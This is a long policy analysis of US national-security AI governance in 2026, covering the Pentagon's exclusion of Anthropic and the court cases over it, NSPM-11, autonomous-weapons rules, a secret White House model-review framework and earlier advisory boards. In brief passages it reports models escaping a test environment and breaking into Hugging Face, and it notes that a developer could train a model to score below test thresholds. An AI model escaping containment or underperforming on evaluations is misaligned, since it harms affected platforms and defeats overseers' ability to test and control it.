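| Statute | Section 3252 of title 10, first enacted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
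| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, as the majority read it |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion stands |

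Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on the merits in August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing before acting, and gone beyond the statute. Pentagon regulations call for the Under Secretary for Intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, made the assessment instead.

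The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. In March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, the government argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Judge Lin stressed that the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

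The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It said Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California injunction covered separate measures and was still in force in August, although the Congressional Research Service wrote that the D.C. Circuit's order had undone it.

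In September the court upheld the exclusion, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also held that Anthropic's lack of a remote switch didn't matter, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions.

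That reasoning could apply to any frontier lab, since all of them train their models and none can fully predict the results. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic differed from its rivals in having refused the clause. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to give in to Hegseth or "risk being designated a national security threat".

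The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increased uncertainty for companies that sell to the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former officials from both parties' administrations, including Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence, filed a brief in support. According to Vincent, they argued that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour.

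The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. A news search in early December found no decision, so for now Anthropic remains excluded under one designation, though it has won against the other.

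The two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted during the same few weeks, and their readings have different implications for companies that advise the government. If Judge Lin is right, the Pentagon punished a company for publicly saying what the limits should be, and executives on an advisory board have reason to keep such opinions to themselves. If the D.C. Circuit is right, they can speak freely but may face serious consequences for refusing to sign. Under either reading, an official who hears no objection from a vendor can't be sure that the vendor has none. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket shows no brief from either company through August.

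### What NSPM-11 means for vendors

The January strategy applied to the Pentagon. NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June while both cases were pending, also covers the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Its public text does not contain the phrase "any lawful use", but several provisions limit how vendors can restrict the government.

Section 2(a) requires agencies to maintain "deep, proactive partnerships with industry". The stated purpose is to make the most advanced frontier models widely available "without delay". Companies are therefore partners in supplying AI, with no stated role in writing policy.

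Section 2(c), on control of deployed systems, requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. On the most natural reading, the government can approve a modification, such as an update, but the ban on being able to disable a system has no exception.

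Claude Gov arguably met this standard already, because Anthropic could not alter or shut down a deployed model. OpenAI's arrangement is harder to reconcile with it, because the company runs its own safety controls in the cloud. If a vendor's filter blocks a naval planner's request for a list of targets, the vendor has prevented a use of the system, even if the filter made a mistake. Read literally, the section would also cover any cloud provider that can switch off its own servers. Agencies will presumably settle for contract terms that forbid a shutdown, so the details will again depend on private negotiation.

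Section 2(d) of the memorandum, on accountability, prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and the use of AI to censor speech or embed ideological bias. It holds commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the document "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The section does not address Amodei's objection, which was about lawful surveillance.

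Section 3(b) requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. The rule also covers subcontracts, so a lab cannot avoid it by selling through Palantir or a cloud provider. An agency can end a contract for default, which treats the vendor as having broken it, or for convenience, which requires no fault.

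The memorandum does not define what counts as a pattern. A lab that repeatedly built ideological bias into its models would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether a lab would qualify if it politely turned down an "any lawful use" clause in three successive negotiations. An agency head could say that the lab had obstructed the rapid adoption that section 2(a) calls for, and the lab could reply that declining to sell is not misconduct. Because the lab could lose all its national security contracts, it has a reason to sign before anyone has to decide whether its refusals count.

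Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations, testing and sharing information about threats. The agency head must report each exception to two senior White House advisers within 30 days. These exceptions would suit work that agencies were already doing with Anthropic. In April, after Trump's order to stop using its products, the company had briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The government evidently wanted some of Anthropic's products even while it argued in court that the company could not be trusted.

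### Directive 3000.09 after the September deadline

Section 3(a) gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. The update must be consistent with section 2, so the Pentagon must fit its weapons policy to a memorandum whose first aim is faster adoption. The section requires respect for the chain of command but does not mention companies, outside experts or public comment.

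Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth in June what analysis the rewrite was based on. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, his main concerns were that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that the United States could lose access to bases in other countries after a serious accident. He was also concerned that an adversary might deliberately cause such an accident by manipulating a system the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. Gallego also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon unit, had staff assigned to preventing civilian harm, and requested answers by 26 June.

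It is not publicly known whether Hegseth met the deadline. A news search in early December 2026 found no report of a new directive, but the Pentagon may still have issued one. There is also no public account of what changed or whether the Pentagon consulted a company. Members of Congress may know more, because the Secretary must give the defence committees a 30-day notice.

The Pentagon has meanwhile continued to pursue autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the new command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command will need to know which weapons require senior review, so the silence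 about the directive is a practical problem for its staff as well as for vendors.

If a new text appears, the first parts to compare with the 2023 version are the definition of an autonomous weapon, the list of systems exempt from senior review, the testing requirements and the waiver for urgent need. Tan argued in July that the definitions needed an update, not an overhaul. The comparison would show what changed, but the Pentagon would have to release drafts or records of its meetings for readers to learn who asked for the changes.

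### The bills in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee completed its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorization act five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. The draft would write the directive's review process into law, so Hegseth or a successor could not abolish the reviews by rewriting the directive. It would also require human supervision, including a way to stop the weapon. These requirements would impose part of the limit on autonomous weapons that Anthropic had wanted, with Congress setting it instead of a vendor.

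Companies have no seat in the directive's reviews, and the draft would not obviously give them one. A company would still have to supply test data and could still lobby the committee. The committee's approval of the draft in June was an early step. The House writes its own version of the act, and both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the President.

A bill from October deals directly with the labs. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, which Vincent (2026) described in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. It would mainly cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Defense would have to issue regulations requiring those companies to report:

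- their security practices, and who has access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work);
- thefts, sabotage and other serious incidents;
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took autonomous actions that nobody had prompted.

The bill would give companies 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as a theft of model weights, and seven days to report a serious flaw or worrying model behaviour once they found it to be material. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete. The bill also provides for voluntary guidance. It was a proposal when Vincent reported on it on 8 October.

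This bill would let the Pentagon demand information from companies. That would reduce one danger of an informal working group, where a lab can choose which of its model's failures to mention. The Pentagon would still depend on the labs to detect and describe most of the failures, but a false certification is riskier for a company than an incomplete briefing. If the Pentagon issued the regulations as general procurement rules, it would probably have to invite public comment on them.

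### What companies lost and what they gained

The 2026 rules took away much of the vendors' control over how the government uses their models. Before January, a lab could prohibit a few uses of its models and still sell to the Pentagon, which had not complained about Anthropic's limits. Now a lab that wants a stricter limit than the law provides must either persuade officials to make an exception, build the limit into its product and hope that section 2(c) does not apply, or give up the sale. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures against it would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

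The same rules also benefit companies willing to accept the terms. NSPM-11 gave agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes to bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors. It ordered a plan for computing resources that should include new high-security facilities, which would likely create work for cloud providers and chip makers. It also directed agencies to help willing companies protect their technology by vetting staff, sharing intelligence about threats and doing joint security research that the private sector "cannot undertake alone". Labs would otherwise pay for much of this protection themselves. One stated aim is to counter malicious distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a competitor's model.

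Eight companies had agreements for classified networks by May, including Reflection, which had no award in July 2025. Buying from several vendors helps newcomers but weakens every established supplier, because the Pentagon can replace any one of them more easily. These rules make it easier for rivals to enter, whereas George Stigler's theory of regulation would predict that incumbents seek rules that keep rivals out.

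Capture is an unlikely explanation for the companies' loss of control, since a major vendor fought it in public and in court. It is harder to rule out for the companies' gains, because labs and cloud providers benefit from faster procurement, and neither the January strategy nor NSPM-11 came with a public record of who had advised on it. But the government also had its own reasons. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites "surging demand" for AI inside the national security agencies, and the memorandum refers to "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Without evidence that companies changed the text, their profiting from it is not enough to call it capture.

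Competition between vendors influenced the outcome, even if no rival lobbied for it. Hegseth used the other companies' silence as an argument against Anthropic, and their willingness to sell made his threat credible. Whether that was good for the public depends on who should set the limits. People who think elected leaders should decide will think the government was right to refuse a vendor a veto, while those who share Amodei's view that the law has fallen behind will object that the government removed a safeguard before Congress had replaced it.

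Anthropic also negotiated alone, and the result might have been different if several labs had negotiated together. OpenAI publicly claimed similar red lines within days of Hegseth's ultimatum. If several labs had raised these limits together beforehand, Hegseth could not have told Amodei that the other vendors had never mentioned the problem.

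## Two federal forums on frontier AI security, 2024 and 2026

In July 2026 three rival labs, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, jointly proposed edits to a draft White House framework on how officials would examine powerful new models before release. Their proposals did not concern weapons or surveillance. The White House finished the framework in August and kept it private. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security had consulted many of the same companies through a much larger board, which published its main product. Neither forum belonged to the Pentagon or wrote rules for weapons, but the 2026 framework relies on a Pentagon agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), to decide which models it covers.

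### The Homeland Security board

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, and Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced its members on 26 April 2024. The board was to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, banks and water systems. According to The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder, CEOs of Microsoft, Nvidia*, Mayorkas listed defence first among his examples of the 16 sectors involved.

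The board began with 22 members besides Mayorkas.

| Type | Founding members |
|---|---|
| Frontier labs and cloud providers | Chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Amazon Web Services |
| Chip makers | Chief executives of Nvidia and AMD |
| Other technology companies | Chief executives of IBM, Cisco and Adobe |
| Infrastructure operators | Chief executives of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum |
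| Defence contractor | Chief executive of Northrop Grumman |
| Officials | The White House science adviser, the governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle |
| Civil rights and policy groups | Leaders or scholars from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Humane Intelligence and the Brookings Institution |
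| Academics | Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University |

Company executives held 13 of the board's 22 seats. Its membership was still much more varied than that of the working group OpenAI described in March 2026, whose announced members were all vendors or Pentagon staff.

Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 lets the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt an advisory committee entirely from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, as long as a notice in the Federal Register gives the committee's purpose and membership. Most agency heads have no exemption this simple. Secretary Mayorkas used the power for the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. The Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) gives only one reason, "the sensitive nature of the subject matter involved".

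The notice still kept some features of the Act. It required the department to ensure a balanced membership, capped the board at 35 members and set two-year terms. Mayorkas chaired the board without a vote. Every member sat as a representative, so none went through a conflict-of-interest review. Sam Altman, for example, openly represented OpenAI.

On 14 November 2024 the department and the board published the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. According to Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, the framework was a response to the board's finding that everyone in the AI supply chain needed clear guidance. Its recommendations for cloud providers were to vet their hardware and software suppliers, control access to their systems, protect their data centres, and give customers a way to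 report suspicious activity. Its recommendations for AI developers were to design for security from the start, test models for dangerous capabilities, bias and failures, and support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure. It also included recommendations for infrastructure operators, civil society and government.

All of this was voluntary, as the law firm blog Alston Privacy noted. A water company that let a model control its pumps could cite the framework when asking the developer for test results, but it could not force the developer to share them.

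The companies had helped write a list of their own duties, and a voluntary list places little burden on a company. But the list included independent assessments, which a drafter concerned only with the companies' convenience would probably have left out. Outsiders have only the final version, so they cannot tell who proposed or resisted that item, though they can ask a company whether it complies with the list.

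The board lasted about nine months. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois. That removed one of the board's two legal bases, but a new secretary could have kept the board under the Homeland Security Act. The same day, the department's acting head ended all memberships of its advisory committees. The framework had never been binding, so it did not have to be repealed.

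### The June 2026 order

The second forum grew out of alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company held back from public release in spring 2026 because of its ability to find security flaws in software. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, then held one meeting with technology and security companies and another with their trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. Another early idea was a working group of executives and officials, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

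The government already had a civilian tester for AI models, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release, and it had renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Trump's order of 2 June gave the leading role to other agencies.

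Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to produce two things within 60 days. One was a classified benchmark of the hacking abilities of AI models. The other was a voluntary framework, designed with AI developers. A developer that chose to take part would be able to:

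1. ask the government whether a model under development was a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision, consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon representatives.
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use.
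3. choose, together with the government, the "trusted partners" that would get the model early, so that they could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". Many news reports described them as a period before public release, which could be much later. If a lab planned to let a few banks use a model on 1 October and the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

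The order also says that the section does not authorize a mandatory licence or permit for new models. It gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through its standards institute.

### How ninety days became thirty

Trump had been due to sign an earlier version on 21 May. The White House had already invited top AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump rejected the draft hours before the signing, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, raised concerns.

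*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, finds two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order. The signed order cut the government's access from up to 90 days to 30, though some people in the industry had pushed for 14. It also routed consultation with the standards institute through the Secretary of Commerce. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the result "a minor win for the tech industry", since the government still decides which models count and a voluntary system could later become mandatory.

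The shortening of the review window is the largest change in the episode whose before and after are both known, and it happened before the framework existed. The companies wanted a shorter window and got one, though not as short as some had asked for. That is good evidence of influence, but whether it is capture depends on how long a competent review takes. If NSA testers can find a model's dangerous abilities in three weeks, the longer window would mainly have delayed sales and kept a useful defensive tool from hospitals and banks, but if they need two months, the public lost something when the window was shortened.

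While officials worked on the voluntary framework, the government was already intervening in model releases, so labs deciding whether to join knew it could act without such a scheme. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. Later that month two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Altman told staff this was "not our preferred long term model".

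### Who saw a draft before the August meeting

The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. It briefed companies the next day. Reports differ on what those companies knew before the briefing.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported on Monday that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft. Semafor reported on Tuesday morning, citing people familiar with the plans, that firms including those three and Meta had "yet to see details of the framework".

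Most of the evidence supports Axios' account. According to Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*, Politico also reported that the three labs had reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July. The legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider adds that the Office of the National Cyber Director had reportedly circulated the draft and that the companies sent their edits jointly. A White House official told Axios that the administration was engaging with "many more" companies than those three, which implies that the three were involved. Five weeks later, on 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) again reported that industry had returned edits before officials presented the final version.

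Semafor's report may still be accurate if its sources meant the finished text. Meta is not among the labs named as having seen the draft, so the accounts do not conflict about Meta. It is reasonably well established that three labs edited a draft. They probably first saw the final version at the meeting, though this is less certain.

Much less is known about what the edits achieved. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), relaying Politico, reports that the White House accepted one request, about A/B testing, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. The labs presumably did not want every experimental version to trigger its own review. If so, the request raised the kind of practical issue that officials consult companies to learn about, and granting it would also save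 the labs time and money. Without the draft and the final text, outsiders cannot tell whether it was the most important change or a minor one.

The Office of the National Cyber Director hosted the Tuesday meeting. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among the attendees. According to a source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Axios refers to several staff-level meetings that day, which may explain the difference. Officials did not let attendees scan or photograph the document, so even companies that attended were working largely from memory a month later.

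The joint edits raise the question of whether the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied, since they look like collective advice. The White House could answer that it set up no group and only sent a draft to three companies, which then chose to combine their replies. That might well be enough to keep the consultation outside the Act. Reports of the drafting mention no charter, public notice or minutes. The Homeland Security board was exempt from the Act, yet it left a clearer record than the White House consultation.

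### What the framework reportedly contains

Accounts of the text come from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two conditions. One source described the approach to Axios as the government telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one.

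That vagueness is only a small problem for a large lab, since it can ask the officials it already deals with, but a company outside the briefings has to guess.

Companies were told they should submit models as close to release as possible. Various officials would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan reads this as a restriction on the lab's own staff. If so, it would partly address the danger that a company may use a powerful model internally before anyone outside has tested it, which release rules usually miss. In July, OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

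The final version has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly. The omission suits the labs, which would otherwise have to publicize their own failures. But there is no account of such a process in the draft, so there is no evidence that the labs had it removed. Trump had not asked for one in his order either.

The exclusion of open models, whose weights anyone can download, is harder to interpret. The order refers to "AI models" without distinguishing open from closed ones. The framework covers only closed models and expressly does not restrict open ones after release. Nvidia, a major US developer of open models, sent staff to the August meetings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and two cabinet members the week before, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The timing suggests that Huang may have influenced the exclusion, but no report states what he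 asked for or whether the exclusion was already in the July draft.

It's also unclear whom the exclusion helps. Developers of open models avoid a review, which might let them catch up with the leaders, but some of them told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Chinese labs produce many of the best open models, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the exclusion could give them a "boost". Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy replied, in effect, that a voluntary scheme was never going to reach Chinese companies. According to Mitchell, officials said at the August meeting that they might add open models later.

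### The decision not to publish

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* first reported on 4 August that the administration would share the framework only with participating companies. The order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework. A White House official had told Axios the day before that the administration would not necessarily share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified.

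Mitchell reports two defences of the decision, national security and the fact that the document was still evolving. The first has some merit, because details about how the government stores an unreleased model could help someone steal it, and a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to score below the threshold. But both concerns apply to particular passages, which officials could black out. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". The second defence is weaker, because agencies often publish drafts and revise them later.

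The more immediate complaint from companies that had not been invited was that they had to decide whether to submit a model under terms they had not read. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that some would stay out for that reason. Smaller labs and open-model developers also worried that a safety framework discussed among a few dominant firms would influence the whole market. Stan (2026) makes the same point about competition in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. This situation is closer to George Stigler's theory than anything in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because the established firms know rules that possible challengers have not seen. The advantage is limited, however, because the scheme is voluntary and many companies with less advanced models would fall outside it anyway.

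Critics came from both left and right. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected that the public could not judge the benchmarks or see who was helping to write the framework. Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, had asked before the meeting which agencies decide that a model is a security risk, by what standards, and what a company can do if it disagrees.

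Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning technology think tank, filed a public records request. Hammond argued that the cyber director's office and the agencies involved cannot claim executive privilege, which protects some presidential communications, and that a final agency decision is a public record. The government could still withhold classified passages or companies' trade secrets.

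In September, more than two dozen organizations from left and right asked the White House to release the text of the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not done so as of 10 September. A news search in early December found no sign that it had published the framework since.

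The administration did publicize a different agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed after a meeting with Trump at the end of September. It calls for internal controls on models, independent audits, and a committee of each company's board to review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Outsiders can cite it, like the Homeland Security framework of 2024, against a company that falls short, but they can't learn from it how the government tests a model or what happens when one does badly.

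### Why a cybersecurity framework matters for the military

The NSA protects US military networks and also breaks into foreign ones. A model that can find unknown software flaws can help with both jobs. A Semafor column argued that the framework's real value is the head start it gives the government, including on offensive cyber capabilities, and that officials would want to keep that private anyway.

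On that view, the review is partly a customer's early look at the model. The order calls for requirements on how the government may use a model during the 30 days, but leaves them to the unpublished framework. Suppose the NSA's testers discover during a review that a model can break into a type of router used by a foreign army. The framework may forbid them to act on that discovery until the developer has released the model, or it may not address the issue. The public and most of the lab's employees cannot find out which.

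The tests may also influence what the armed forces buy, although the order does not make a good result a condition of any contract. The order directs CISA to help agencies obtain covered frontier models for cyber defence where appropriate, and NSPM-11, signed three days later, calls for the most advanced models to be available to national security agencies without delay. A military command choosing between two models would have good reason to ask the NSA what it had found. A lab whose model had done well would then enter negotiations with a recommendation that a developer of open models could not get, because the framework makes no provision for open models.

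Companies have commercial reasons to cooperate, even though nobody can force them to. One source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Tucker reported that, in the same week as the White House meeting, technology companies were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts.

The shift towards security agencies also reduced what the public could learn from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the civilian tester. Officials told the center to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI under civilian oversight, said its governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen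 and questioned". Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

In late July the Pentagon was still excluding Anthropic from purchases for national security systems as a supply-chain risk, and government lawyers were defending that decision in court. In the same weeks the White House was taking Anthropic's edits on a framework under which the NSA, part of the Pentagon, would judge the company's models. Officials could distrust Anthropic as a supplier and still need its help, because very few organizations had built a model like Mythos and could explain what a test of one should involve. Information capture usually starts with that kind of dependence, which here gave Anthropic a say in the testing rules after it had lost its say in its contract.

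## The Defense Innovation Board and the Pentagon's AI ethics principles

Between 2018 and 2020, technology executives helped write the Pentagon's ethical principles for military AI, and the public had far more access to the process than the White House allowed for its 2026 testing framework. The Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, to propose the principles. The board voted on a text at an open meeting in October 2019, and the Pentagon adopted an edited version in February 2020. Both versions are public, so anyone can check what the Pentagon changed.

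### The board and its company members

The Pentagon announced the board in March 2016 to help it adopt new technology faster. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Reisinger (2016), in *Alphabet’s Eric Schmidt Will School Pentagon on Innovation*. By the time of the vote the board had 16 members, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles*. At least four of the people who served in 2019 or early 2020 had current ties to large AI or cloud companies:

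- Schmidt was a technical adviser to Alphabet in 2019, as Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) noted. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, estimates that he made $19 billion during his time at Google and says he has put money into many start-ups with possible military uses.
- Milo Medin was Google's vice president for wireless services.
- Kurt DelBene was Microsoft's executive vice president for corporate strategy.
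- Marne Levine was a vice president at Facebook. She attended the board's March 2020 meeting but is not on the list of members present for the vote in October.

The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) list 12 voting members at the October meeting. Three of them had ties to Google or Microsoft. Most of the others were academics, including specialists in robotics and control systems from MIT, Caltech and Duke. Two had been aerospace executives.

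Members worked unpaid as special government employees, as Schmidt explained in the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020). The Pentagon therefore had to review their financial interests, which the Department of Homeland Security did not have to do for the "representatives" on its 2024 board. But special government employees normally disclose their finances on a confidential form, so the public could not judge any conflicts for itself. According to Fortune (2019), an employee who policed conflicts of interest on Pentagon boards sent an urgent warning in August 2017 about a plan to swear in Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, as a member of an influential advisory board.

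In December 2022, after Schmidt had left, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, cited reports that companies he had invested in won multimillion-dollar Pentagon contracts. She argued that his investments and the lack of public disclosure made the boards look like tools for "influence-peddling" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2022). She did not allege that he had distorted the ethics principles.

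### Fifteen months of drafting

Pentagon leaders asked for the principles in July 2018, and Schmidt gave the job to the Defense Innovation Board's science and technology subcommittee. In August, according to a supporting document to the board's *AI Principles*, the Pentagon set up a working group drawn from about 25 of its own organizations. The group included military lawyers and met monthly with officials from partner countries.

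The board then held closed sessions with outside experts at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford between January and April 2019. It planned a public listening session to go with each. It held the closed session at Harvard but cancelled the public one, because a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes the Federal Register and the board could not give the notice that the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires.

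The supporting document lists 38 participants in the expert sessions. Six worked for OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Facebook. One of them was Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, who seven years later lost Anthropic's Pentagon business over limits on weapons and surveillance. The board separately interviewed two Google policy staff and another OpenAI researcher. Opponents of autonomous weapons also attended the sessions, including Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association. So did a policy adviser from the legal division of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

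Members of the public sent in almost 200 pages of comments. In one, MITRE (2021), a non-profit research organization that also supported the board's project, cited a US warship's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. MITRE suggested that a missile with AI might have recognized the airliner and turned away. According to a comment from the Australian National University, some principles common in civilian lists should apply quite differently to defence, or not at all.

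Before the public saw the principles, more than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians "cross-examined" the draft. The board says it adjusted the text to avoid compromising "mission effectiveness". It also tested the principles in a classified session and a tabletop exercise.

Heather Roff, an ethicist and outside expert attached to the board, surveyed the AI principles other organizations had published, then wrote the text with members of the subcommittee. She was previously a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, according to a biography published by Government Executive. Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check* reported that the board began with 25 draft principles and reduced them to five.

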